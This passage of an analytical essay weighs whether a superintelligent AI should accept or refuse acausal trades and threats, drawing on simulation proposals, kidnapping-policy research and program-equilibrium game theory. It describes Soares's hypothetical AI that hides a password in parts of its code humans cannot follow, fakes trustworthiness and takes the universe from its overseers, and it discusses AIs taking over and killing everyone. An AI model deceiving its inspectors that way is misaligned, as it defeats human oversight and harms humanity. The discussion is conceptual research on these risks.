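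Matolcsi also describes an AI for which his own baseline gives the wrong result. The AI is always miserable and wishes it had never existed, but it resists being switched off because it still wants to make paperclips. Copies of it would be worse off than if they had never been created, so he thinks it might treat their creation as a threat and refuse to give in. For moral reasons, he would not simulate such an AI. If one took over the real Earth, it could therefore conclude that no humans like us were simulating it and that it was free to kill everyone.

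### Proposals that only look honest

Agreeing on a baseline would help an AI only with parties that mean what they propose. Soares gives the example of an AI that wants to look trustworthy. Humans have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and would release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, understand most of it, and judge that it has an even chance of keeping its word, so the deal is worth a quarter of the universe to them. This seems better than they could expect from the next AI, so they let it out.

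In Soares's example, the AI has hidden a few extra parts in its mind that the humans could not follow. These parts make the AI cooperate only with those who understand it well enough to find a password, "potato". An alien superintelligence that reads the same code finds the password, so the AI cooperates with it. The humans miss the password, so the AI takes the whole universe from them instead of half, and it can still trade with anyone capable of reading it properly.

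Soares accepts that an honest AI has good reason to make its honesty easy to check. But a dishonest AI has an even better reason to fake this, and if humans cannot follow the whole mind, it can use any argument the honest AI could make. Hiding dishonesty in extra complexity may put off partners who could have understood a simpler mind, and Soares says he does not know how much hidden complexity would be worth that risk.

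An AI considering an acausal proposal has even less to examine than those humans, because it has only its own model of a distant party and not that party's code. If the model is simpler than the mind it represents, it may leave out the part that determines whether the party will keep its side of the deal. A mature superintelligence might be able to model a simple partner completely. A young AI dealing with simulators who control much of a universe cannot inspect them to see whether they will keep their side, although they can inspect it.

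Even the sparing offer, which Matolcsi means kindly, involves much deception. Besides false skies and altered sensors, he suggests simulating some civilisations less competent than ours, so that an AI on the real Earth might suspect that better-organised humans had succeeded elsewhere. Other simulations could have a much smaller universe, which would make the AI suspect the world outside was larger and richer. He also considers tampering with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances. An AI on the real Earth then could not trust its own low estimate. Matolcsi is not sure such tampering would be ethical.

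His terms also penalise the AI for examining the proposal, because they forbid it to test whether its world is real before it commits. Soares objected to a similar feature of Greenblatt's insurance scheme, in which civilisations agree to insure one another before they know how competent they are. He compared it to a contract that is "void if you read the fine print". He thought anyone offered such a contract should ask whether the payment is worth more than the information they would have to give up.

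The sparing offer does fairly well on this test. Suppose an AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated, and believes that the simulators would reward it. If it commits without checking, it expects to gain 4.5 planets (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1). If it could first find out for free whether its world is real, it would give up the Earth only in a simulation and would expect to gain five. The information is therefore worth half a planet, much less than the reward. But this assumes that the AI could learn only whether its world is real. If an investigation could also reveal that the simulators never give the reward, or that they want something quite different, the information could be worth far more.

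Even an honest proposer would want to ban testing, because if an AI on the real Earth could establish that its world was real, it would have no reason to spare anyone and the scheme would save nobody. A cheat would want the same ban for a different reason, so an AI would learn very little from the ban about who was making the proposal.

Soares later suggested that honest aliens who were close enough could reveal themselves instead of hiding and paying an AI two stars to leave one to the humans. They could buy the humans from the AI for one star and give the humans another. The AI could then see who was paying, and the deal would no longer be acausal. Matolcsi still wanted some hidden simulations for cases where an AI could tell that no friendly aliens were within reach, but in those cases the AI also has no way to check the promise.

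### Which proposals the AI would consider

An AI has to think of an acausal proposal before examining it. It cannot consider every possible mind, so it will probably focus on parties that seem common, powerful or especially interested in it. Hostile parties can try to fit that description. In Arbital's scenario, a distant superintelligence does this by running many copies of a young AI, or by making the AI expect that the superintelligence has done so.

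The parties with the most to gain from acceptance have the most reason to make this effort. They may also model the screener to learn which proposals it would accept. Honest parties want to be accepted too, but they have to deliver what they promise. An honest civilisation with ten planets can offer at most ten, while a liar can promise a thousand. An AI that simply favoured the largest offer would therefore favour liars. Any other sign of good faith has the same weakness if a liar can produce it as easily as an honest party can.

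A low error rate may not protect an AI much against hostile proposals. Suppose its screening procedure wrongly accepts one in a million hostile proposals chosen at random. A hostile party with a good model of the procedure could test ten million versions on that model, expect about ten to pass, and use one of those. The AI would then face a proposal selected to exploit its mistakes, so the error rate from random tests would be a poor guide to its risk.

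Some of Matolcsi's commenters thought this made his whole approach unsafe. One argued that anyone could copy his reasoning to mug an AI that accepted it, so such an AI would never last long enough to take over the world. Greenblatt agreed that some AIs would be vulnerable, particularly those that could be swayed by the number of simulations alone. He expected that many others would also be mugging them, and that competition would leave little profit for humans. But he did not regard the basic trade as a mugging, because the AI would gain more than it gave up. He is right that this separates a trade from a mugging, but a mugger would also claim that the AI would gain.

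If a screener could predict every proposer perfectly, cheats would get nothing from it and have no reason to try. The danger comes from the screener's mistakes, and depends on how often it makes them and how much harm each one does.

### When screening is worthwhile

Suppose that a share b of the proposals an AI considers are good and the rest are hostile. It correctly accepts a good proposal with probability t and gains g from it. It wrongly accepts a hostile one with probability f and loses l. Examining any proposal costs k. If refusing a proposal without examining it is worth zero, screening is better than refusal when

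b × t × g − (1 − b) × f × l > k.

The first term is the expected gain from good proposals and the second is the expected loss from hostile ones. The following figures are invented and measured in planets. A good proposal gives the AI ten planets in exchange for one, so g = 9. The AI recognises 80% of good proposals, loses 100 planets whenever it accepts a hostile one, and uses a tenth of a planet to examine each proposal.

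| Good proposals (b) | Hostile proposals wrongly accepted (f) | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result after examination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.90 | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.09 | +0.53 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.072 | 0.099 | −0.127 |

If one proposal in ten is good, an AI should screen proposals only if it wrongly accepts fewer than about one in 145 hostile ones (0.7%). An AI that wrongly accepts 1% of them should refuse every proposal, but if it can cut that rate to 0.1%, it should screen.

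The last row shows what happens if hostile proposals multiply. There are as many good proposals as before, but now 99 hostile ones for each of them instead of nine. Screening is a mistake again, even though the AI is just as accurate. It would be a mistake even if the AI caught every hostile proposal, because the expected gain is only 0.072 planets, which is less than the examination uses up. At an error rate of 0.1%, screening is worthwhile only if at least 2.7% of the proposals the AI examines are good.

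The loss may also be far greater than a hundred planets, since the paperclip maximiser in Arbital's example wants the whole universe. By the rough figures used earlier, the reachable universe is worth about 3 × 10²⁹ planets. If the AI could lose all of that to a hostile proposal, and one proposal in ten were good, it could accept only about two hostile proposals in every 10³⁰ before its expected losses exceeded its expected gains. No realistic screening procedure could be trusted to be that accurate. Screening for gains of this size therefore makes sense only if the AI can limit how much it could lose from a single proposal.

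The model leaves out how the AI's policy affects who makes proposals. If hostile parties know that the AI screens proposals, they have a reason to make more that might pass, which would lower b and raise f. The model also leaves out the harm done if a party carries out a threat after the AI refuses. Refusal looks better if it discourages threats than if it doesn't.

The AI can work out or control some of the inputs. It can measure how much computing it takes to examine a proposal, though it may not know how dangerous it is to model a hostile mind. It can work out what it would gain if a promise were kept, and it has some control over how much it puts at risk. It can also test its detection rate on honest proposals it makes up, but these may not resemble real ones.

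Nobody can estimate the share of good proposals, because that would require counting minds that nobody can observe. The false-acceptance rate is just as hard to establish, because an AI can test itself against tricks it knows but cannot count the ones it has failed to notice. It will not learn about them from experience either. If it accepts the sparing offer on the real Earth, it gives up the planet and hears nothing more, whether distant simulators reward its copies, cheat them, or never existed.

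## Does refusing everything stop the threats?

Making a threat takes effort, and carrying it out usually takes resources too, so a threatener that is sure of being refused has little reason to start. This deterrence argument for blanket refusal depends on certain conditions. An AI facing distant minds meets some of them better than a government facing kidnappers does, and others less well.

### The threatener's calculation

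Suppose a target complies with a threat with probability q. The threatener gains G if the target complies, pays E to carry out the threat if it refuses, and pays M to make the threat in either case. Threatening is worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × E + M,

which means that q has to exceed (E + M)/(G + E).

Tobias Baumann gives a simple example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. If making the threat is free, it is worthwhile for her when the chance that Bob will pay is more than one in three. If making the threat costs her $100, that chance must be more than 40%. If Alice knows that Bob will never pay, she can only lose by threatening him and pressing the button.

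Alice could also bluff, in which case she loses only the resources she used to make the threat. If making it takes no resources, Bob's certain refusal leaves her indifferent between threatening him and not. An empty threat does Bob no harm.

The break-even point is much lower for the distant simulator that Arbital describes, which hopes to gain everything a young AI might ever own by running some copies of that AI. If preparing and carrying out the threat takes a billionth of what the simulator hopes to gain, the threat is worthwhile against any AI that complies more than about once in a billion times. To deter such a simulator, an AI would have to refuse every time, and the simulator would have to be almost certain that it makes no exceptions.

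### Soares's version

In his example, Soares regards human-run simulations as a threat because the AI cares about its own experience. Suppose the simulators give a low reward to every copy that refuses to share the universe. The AI seems to gain by giving in, because most of its copies are in these simulations.

Soares answers that an AI with a logical decision theory would compare whole policies. If it gives in to threats, people threaten it by creating many copies of it, which receive about half the possible reward on average. If it never gives in, people have no reason to create the copies, and it very probably exists only once and receives the full reward.

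The people might reply that they would create the copies regardless. Soares says they would then have to find out that the AI refuses, see that their threat does nothing, and still spend their resources on punishing it. Anyone who defends the threat by saying it might work has "already lost", because that reason no longer holds once they know the AI refuses.

This is a good argument against a threatener that hopes to gain from its threats. It is weaker as a claim about every threatener, and Soares calls it a "pretty-strong guess" that refusing is the better policy against the agents an AI would actually face.

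### Can the threatener see the refusal?

A policy of refusal deters only those who can predict it. If a simulator thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI will make an exception, and making the threat takes a billionth of the resources it would gain if the AI gave in, its expected gain is about a thousand times the resources it uses. It will therefore make the threat, the AI will refuse, and the simulator may then carry it out.

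Blanket refusal has the advantage of being a simple rule, so a threatener can predict it more easily. The threatener needs to establish only that the AI never acts on unverifiable proposals. To predict an AI that judges each proposal on its merits, the threatener would have to reproduce that judgment. Baumann similarly suggests that a "dumb" strategy of never giving in may sometimes be better than a clever one.

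Baumann reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other party's commitments and has to adapt to them. A young AI that has committed to refusing may have this advantage over a distant superintelligence. The superintelligence could read the AI's policy, but the AI could not see whether the superintelligence had committed to punishing refusal. If the AI's answer cannot depend on that commitment, the superintelligence gains nothing by making it.

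The advantage disappears between two mature superintelligences that can read each other completely. The target's refusal might deter the threatener, but the threatener might instead visibly commit to punishing refusal, and the target might give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution to this case and thinks it unclear whether better prediction on both sides helps the threatener or the target.

### Does carrying out the threat cost anything?

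Bob's policy of refusing no longer protects him if the threatener likes carrying out its threats. If pressing the button is worth $200 to Alice after expenses, she gains when Bob refuses.

If the threatener dislikes carrying out the threat, the target can try to make doing so worse for the threatener. In Baumann's example, Bob gets a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. By the formula above, the chance of payment she needs to break even rises from 33% to 71%.

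An AI that strictly refuses every acausal proposal cannot defend itself by retaliating, because that would mean letting the threat change what it does. Even an AI that allowed itself to retaliate could harm a distant threatener only by damaging something in the AI's own region that the threatener valued.

Making threats more expensive to prepare also helps, but Baumann notes that threateners may respond by making bigger threats and demands. If preparation costs Alice $100 and she demands $2,000 instead of $1,000, she breaks even when the chance that Bob pays is 24% rather than 40%. Bob may be less willing to pay the larger sum, though.

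Some threateners may have their own reasons to hold back. An agent whose decisions are correlated with those of similar agents is more likely to be extorted by them if it extorts others. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it knew its own position, might therefore refrain from extortion even after learning that it is the stronger party. Baumann thinks this requires a sufficiently strong correlation. A correlation that strong protects all possible targets, whatever their policy on offers.

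### Agents that blind themselves

A threatener might also bind itself in advance to punish refusal. It could even remove the part of its mind that would notice that the threat was useless. Refusal could then no longer change the threatener's behavior, so the AI would seem to gain nothing by refusing.

Soares expects agents to blind themselves if it lets them take what the AI owns, and to hide the evidence afterwards. He concludes that the AI must refuse these agents as well. Giving in to them would show others that blinding themselves benefits them. An agent that blinds itself gains nothing if the AI never gives in, and it uses up resources on each punishment.

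This reply applies to agents that choose to become unreasonable. Other agents may punish refusal because evolution or an accident made them vindictive, regardless of the AI's policy. Soares accepts that an AI could sensibly give in to these agents if doing so gave no others a reason to imitate them. He doubts this condition holds, because many agents might claim that they inherited their vindictiveness.

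The disagreement is over how many imitators complying would attract. Suppose the AI cannot tell natural punishers from imitators, and being punished is ten times as bad for it as complying with one threat. If it refuses, every natural punisher punishes it. If it complies, it suffers a tenth of that harm for each natural punisher and each imitator. Refusing is better only if complying would attract more than nine imitators for every natural punisher. Nobody knows this ratio for distant minds. The ratio matters less if the AI can tell the two groups apart, because it could then give in only to the natural punishers, but a policy of refusing everything would rule that out.

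Having many extortionists would strengthen the case for refusing. Baumann describes a "threat auction" in which several extortionists try to outdo each other. The target cannot satisfy all of them, so giving in to one does little to protect it. Some may then carry out their threats, but Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would work poorly for the extortionists.

### Why people can ignore these threats

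People have good reason to ignore acausal threats, whatever a superintelligence should do. The LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* for readers who had become frightened of them, often because of Roko's basilisk, a scenario in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help create it. He mostly advises them to stop thinking about the subject. If such threats don't work on people, worrying about them is a waste of time, and if they do, thinking about them is likely to make a person more vulnerable.

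He relies on a 2014 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised one of the logical decision theories. A blackmailing AI would like its target to believe the threat but would rather not use resources to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through only if the target knows the AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a victim of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. Raemon guesses that modeling an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it would take a brain at least the size of a planet.

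One commenter objected that an AI might still carry out the threat if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. That would be worthwhile for the AI if the prize were large enough. But a person who cannot tell whether the AI would follow through behaves the same way in either case, so following through does not make cooperation any more likely.

This reassurance depends on human limitations, and a superintelligence might not share them. Another commenter agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but worried that the argument would no longer apply once advanced AI existed. A superintelligence that could model distant minds accurately might be able to tell a serious threat from a bluff, which would give the threatener a reason to make serious threats. Raemon's essay therefore supports blanket refusal much better for people than for a superintelligence.

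### When governments refuse to pay kidnappers

There are no data on acausal threats, but several governments have had a policy of making no concessions to kidnappers. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) models kidnapping mathematically as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends Selten's results.

In the game, the kidnapper demands a ransom D and the family offers an amount C. The kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage, so he never does so rationally. But he may do it in anger, with probability a × (1 − C/D), where a is the chance that he kills if the family offers nothing. Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies, p the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, and X his loss if they catch him after he releases the hostage. The police then return the ransom. His best demand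 is the largest one that the family will pay in full:

D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − p).

Kidnapping is worthwhile when a × W/(1 + a) is greater than p × X. In an invented example, suppose that W and X are both $1 million and p is 20%. If a is 0.5, the kidnapper demands about $417,000 and expects to gain about $133,000. If a is only 0.1, he expects to lose about $109,000, so he does not kidnap anyone. He profits only because he might act against his own interest, just as Soares's self-blinded agents have power because they cannot stop.

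If the kidnapper knew that the family would offer nothing, he would expect to end up worse off no matter what he demanded. But the family chooses its offer after the kidnapping, when paying is its best choice. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, studied the same problem for a government deciding whether to commit to never negotiating. The government may sincerely intend to refuse, then find that the kidnappers hold somebody so important that refusing would be worse than giving in.

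*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) explains that Lapan and Sandler's no-negotiation policy works only under four conditions. The terrorists must believe the government's pledge not to negotiate. Both sides must have all the relevant information. The terrorists must gain only if their demands are met. The government must also spend enough on security to prevent successful kidnappings. Sandler and Arce consider all four conditions doubtful in practice. The Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot.

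The clearest statistical evidence that refusing works comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a model that estimates how often kidnappings occur and when the rate changes, and applied it to three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained concessions:

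| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimated that the kidnappers' successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. They found that more Americans and Britons would have been kidnapped if their governments had given in, but not that refusing ended the kidnappings. Kidnappers also succeeded about a tenth of the time when they took citizens of some countries and about a fifth of the time or slightly more when they took citizens of others, so comparing these countries cannot show what would happen if q were zero.

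Jenkins, who has studied hostage cases since the 1970s, is less convinced. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, against 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal come first, although this may be because more of their citizens work abroad or because their foreign policies make more enemies. Jenkins also cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, and a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America. Neither found that kidnappers chose victims according to their governments' policies. Comparisons of totals cannot show how many Americans would have been kidnapped under a different policy, so they do not refute Brandt and colleagues' estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on their model, and Jenkins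 thinks more detailed work is needed to reconcile the studies.

Refusal does harm when it fails to deter threats. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but 12% of those from other Western countries. Jenkins thinks the groups' hatred of the United States explains much of the difference.

He argues that the policy may not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it, or care. A group can gain publicity from a kidnapping, use the hostages as shields, or make its demands to somebody else. Argentina's government refused to give in, so urban guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransom payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A superintelligence that refused every threat might likewise divert threateners to AIs that comply.

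Some of these problems would be smaller in the acausal case. A distant simulator may be able to read an AI's policy directly, whereas kidnappers have to judge a government by its speeches and past behavior. The simulator also gets no news coverage from punishing a copy that nobody else can see. But Jenkins finds that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than anything else, and nobody can arrest a distant superintelligence. In Selten's model, this makes p zero, so kidnapping is worthwhile for any positive a and W.

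### What refusing good offers adds

The American policy applies to ransoms and other concessions to terrorists. It doesn't forbid prisoner-of-war exchanges or ordinary trade. The research on kidnapping is therefore evidence about refusing threats, but it doesn't test a policy of refusing good offers too.

In the threatener's calculation, q is the chance that the target complies with a threat. An AI could accept every honest offer and still never comply with a threat, which would make q zero. Bob buying bread from a baker gives Alice no more reason to threaten him. If everyone can tell threats from offers, refusing offers doesn't deter any more threats, and the AI loses whatever the offers were worth.

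This changes if a hostile party can disguise its proposal as a good offer. q is then the chance that the AI accepts the disguised proposal. The hostile party hasn't openly threatened anything, so it no longer needs to punish a refusal. E therefore drops out, and the attempt is worthwhile whenever q × G exceeds M. Suppose an AI accepts one hostile proposal in a thousand, and the hostile party gains 100 planets each time. An attempt then gains a tenth of a planet on average, so it is worthwhile if preparing it takes less than that. If the AI refuses everything, q is zero and no attempt is worthwhile.

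Refusing every proposal deters more than refusing only threats, to the extent that the AI makes mistakes in telling threats from other proposals, or that others believe it does. An AI that accepts some proposals may look like it can be fooled, and if a party stands to gain a billion times what it would lose by trying, even a slight suspicion of this is enough to make it try. Some parties can test disguised threats on a good model of the AI, and they will use one only if it works. Against them, refusing everything adds protection only if the AI's screening has a flaw they can find.

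## Is blanket refusal inferior once agents can read each other's policies?

Blanket refusal protects an AI from its mistakes about who would keep a promise, so the case against refusing is strongest where the AI can read other parties well enough to avoid those mistakes. Game theorists study this situation with open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program.

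### Deals between programs

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two causal agents defect and get 1 each. A one-off acausal trade has the same structure, where cooperating means giving the other side what it wants and defecting means ignoring the proposal.

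In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players choose programs instead of moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player can do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the other player's text with its own, cooperates if they match, and defects if they don't. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

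Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. Any outcome can be achieved in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

This only partly helps critics of refusal, because it covers extortion too. In Baumann's example, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000, so she can reduce his payoff to zero. It is therefore a program equilibrium for Bob to pay her $1,000, and also for him to pay nothing and her not to press the button. If Alice has submitted a program that presses the button unless Bob pays, Bob loses everything by switching to refusal. Agents that can read each other's policies can make credible threats as well as credible promises, and which of these prevails may depend on who commits first.

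### Four programs

Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy of such a program makes the other copy defect against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for programs that respond to what an opponent does, however its programmer wrote it. They compared these four:

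- CooperateBot always cooperates.
- DefectBot always defects.
- FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the same opponent would defect against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

DefectBot represents blanket refusal because it defects whatever it learns about its opponent. PrudentBot's extra condition tests whether its opponent is responsive, since an opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot would benefit an AI that gave nothing in return.

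No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound logic proves only true statements. PrudentBot has the same protection.

### How two FairBots avoid an endless regress

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. If they tried to find out by running each other's code, neither would finish.

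They can settle it by proof because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. If such a system can prove, of some statement S, that "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can also prove S itself. The argument for cooperation takes five steps.

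1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes B true. In the same way, a proof of B makes A true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
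4. The system can establish step 3 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Step 4 relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Logicians can construct a statement L equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. By assumption, a proof of S makes S true. So if L has a proof, S is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, and S follows. The argument is finite, and neither FairBot has to simulate the other simulating it.

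Mutual defection would also have been consistent. The FairBots avoid it because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also examine the reverse program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

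When the reverse program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved this previously open problem by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. An AI that accepted every offer it could not prove dishonest would resemble the reverse program, so an AI needs proof that an offer is honest before accepting it.

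### What refusal loses

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot gets 2 against other FairBots and against PrudentBot, while DefectBot gets only 1 against either. But against CooperateBot, DefectBot gets 3 and FairBot gets 2, because FairBot cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway. If a population has more CooperateBots than FairBots and PrudentBots combined, DefectBot averages more than FairBot.

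PrudentBot removes this advantage. It gets 3 from CooperateBot, as DefectBot does, and 2 from the conditional cooperators, as FairBot does. Against these four opponents, it never does worse than DefectBot and sometimes does better, so it dominates DefectBot. This is the strongest case against blanket refusal, because PrudentBot refuses everything that DefectBot is right to refuse and still makes the profitable deals.

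PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which readers may find unfair. Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, but it hasn't. In a sense it is cooperating, but nobody thinks they owe it new victims in return, because its behavior doesn't depend on any prediction of what its host will do.

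### An opponent that rewards refusal

PrudentBot dominates DefectBot only against the opponents in the table, and adding one more opponent can end that dominance. Suppose a fifth program cooperates with any agent that it can prove would defect against FairBot. DefectBot gets 3 against this program, but PrudentBot gets only 1, because it cooperates with FairBot and the new program therefore defects against it.

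Barasz and colleagues show that no program can avoid this problem. For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. The problem remains even if we compare only what they call modal agents, whose moves depend solely on what they can prove about an opponent's behavior. For any two modal agents that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

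They also describe a family of increasingly slow variants of FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slower ones, so PrudentBot misses some deals even with opponents that aren't trying to punish it.

No policy is best against every possible opponent. This is as much a problem for defenders of refusal as for its critics, so they disagree over which opponents a superintelligence should expect. Barasz and colleagues think agents that reward or punish arbitrary features of other programs are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough against those that do.

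That seems reasonable for programs built only to show that a theorem has exceptions. A program that rewards agents for defecting against FairBot is less contrived. An agent might run one to break up a network of acausal traders, perhaps because the traders had pooled their resources against its own values. The deterrence argument for blanket refusal also relies on parties that treat refusers better than traders, because it assumes that hostile parties leave refusers alone and try to deceive everyone else. Those parties have no reason to treat PrudentBot worse than DefectBot if PrudentBot reads everyone perfectly, but they do if it can make mistakes.

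### Which populations favour refusal?

Suppose that a fraction x of an AI's opponents are conditional cooperators such as FairBot, a fraction y cooperate only with agents that refuse everything, and the rest treat refusers and PrudentBots alike. PrudentBot gains 1 over DefectBot from each conditional cooperator and loses 2 to it on each opponent that rewards refusal. If reading an opponent costs c, PrudentBot is better on average when

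x − 2y > c.

If nobody rewards refusal, a few conditional cooperators are enough to justify reading opponents' policies, provided reading takes few resources. If 3% of opponents reward refusal, more than 6% must be conditional cooperators for reading to be worthwhile. In a population where everyone refuses everything, DefectBot and PrudentBot both get a payoff of 1, but DefectBot does better because PrudentBot also uses resources to read its opponents. Mutual refusal is also a program equilibrium, so an agent gains nothing by being the first to switch to FairBot.

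Duclaux and colleagues tested a larger population of eight programs, including a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, as in a trade where each side can give up one unit to provide the other with three. Averaging their results over one opponent of each kind gives DefectBot 0.75 per game and the limited FairBot about 1.9. DefectBot outscores FairBot only against CooperateBot. Two of FairBot's results depend on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs must be.

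They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs could outperform FairBot in a population of FairBots. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but the populations rarely ended there.

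These results count against blanket refusal if distant minds resemble a random mixture of such programs. But the researchers chose the eight programs, several of them from earlier work on cooperation in this game, and nobody has sampled the minds that a superintelligence might deal with. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms among agents that deal with one another acausally, suggested that the partners are all those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, so exploiters automatically exclude themselves. That definition covers who would count as a partner, but an AI also needs to know how many there are.

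### Agents with limited time

Barasz and colleagues let their programs search for proofs of any length. They caution that their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, partly because the computations could be impossibly long.

Critch dealt with part of this problem by showing that the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't require unlimited reasoning. In his version, FairBot searches for proofs up to a certain length and defects if it finds none. He proved a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, which implies that two of these FairBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

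PrudentBot is harder to adapt. It has to prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that no such proof exists requires proving that the system is consistent. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Barasz and colleagues have PrudentBot use a stronger system for this check, with an added axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

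An agent with a fixed budget can prove that another agent's search has failed only by searching longer itself. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof may have to be longer than anything in the failed search, and how much longer is an open question in logic. PrudentBot makes DefectBot dominated, so this part of the case against refusal requires an AI to reason further than the opponents whose policies it reads. A mature superintelligence might manage that against simpler minds, but it could not count on it against its equals.

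Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, provided the chain of simulations ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 1%, this takes about a hundred levels on average.

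The method leaves the program slightly exploitable. With ε at 1%, the program gets 0.99 against DefectBot instead of 1, while DefectBot gets 1.02 against it. The program therefore does not dominate DefectBot, even in a very simple population. But the loss is small. If slightly more than 1% of opponents run Oesterheld's program and the rest are DefectBots, the program does better on average than DefectBot.

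The partners also do not need to be identical. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) has results in which two of these simulating programs cooperate even if they use different values of ε. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the wider class of programs that simulate their opponents. They consider such programs relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same.

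### Reading a mind that sends no code

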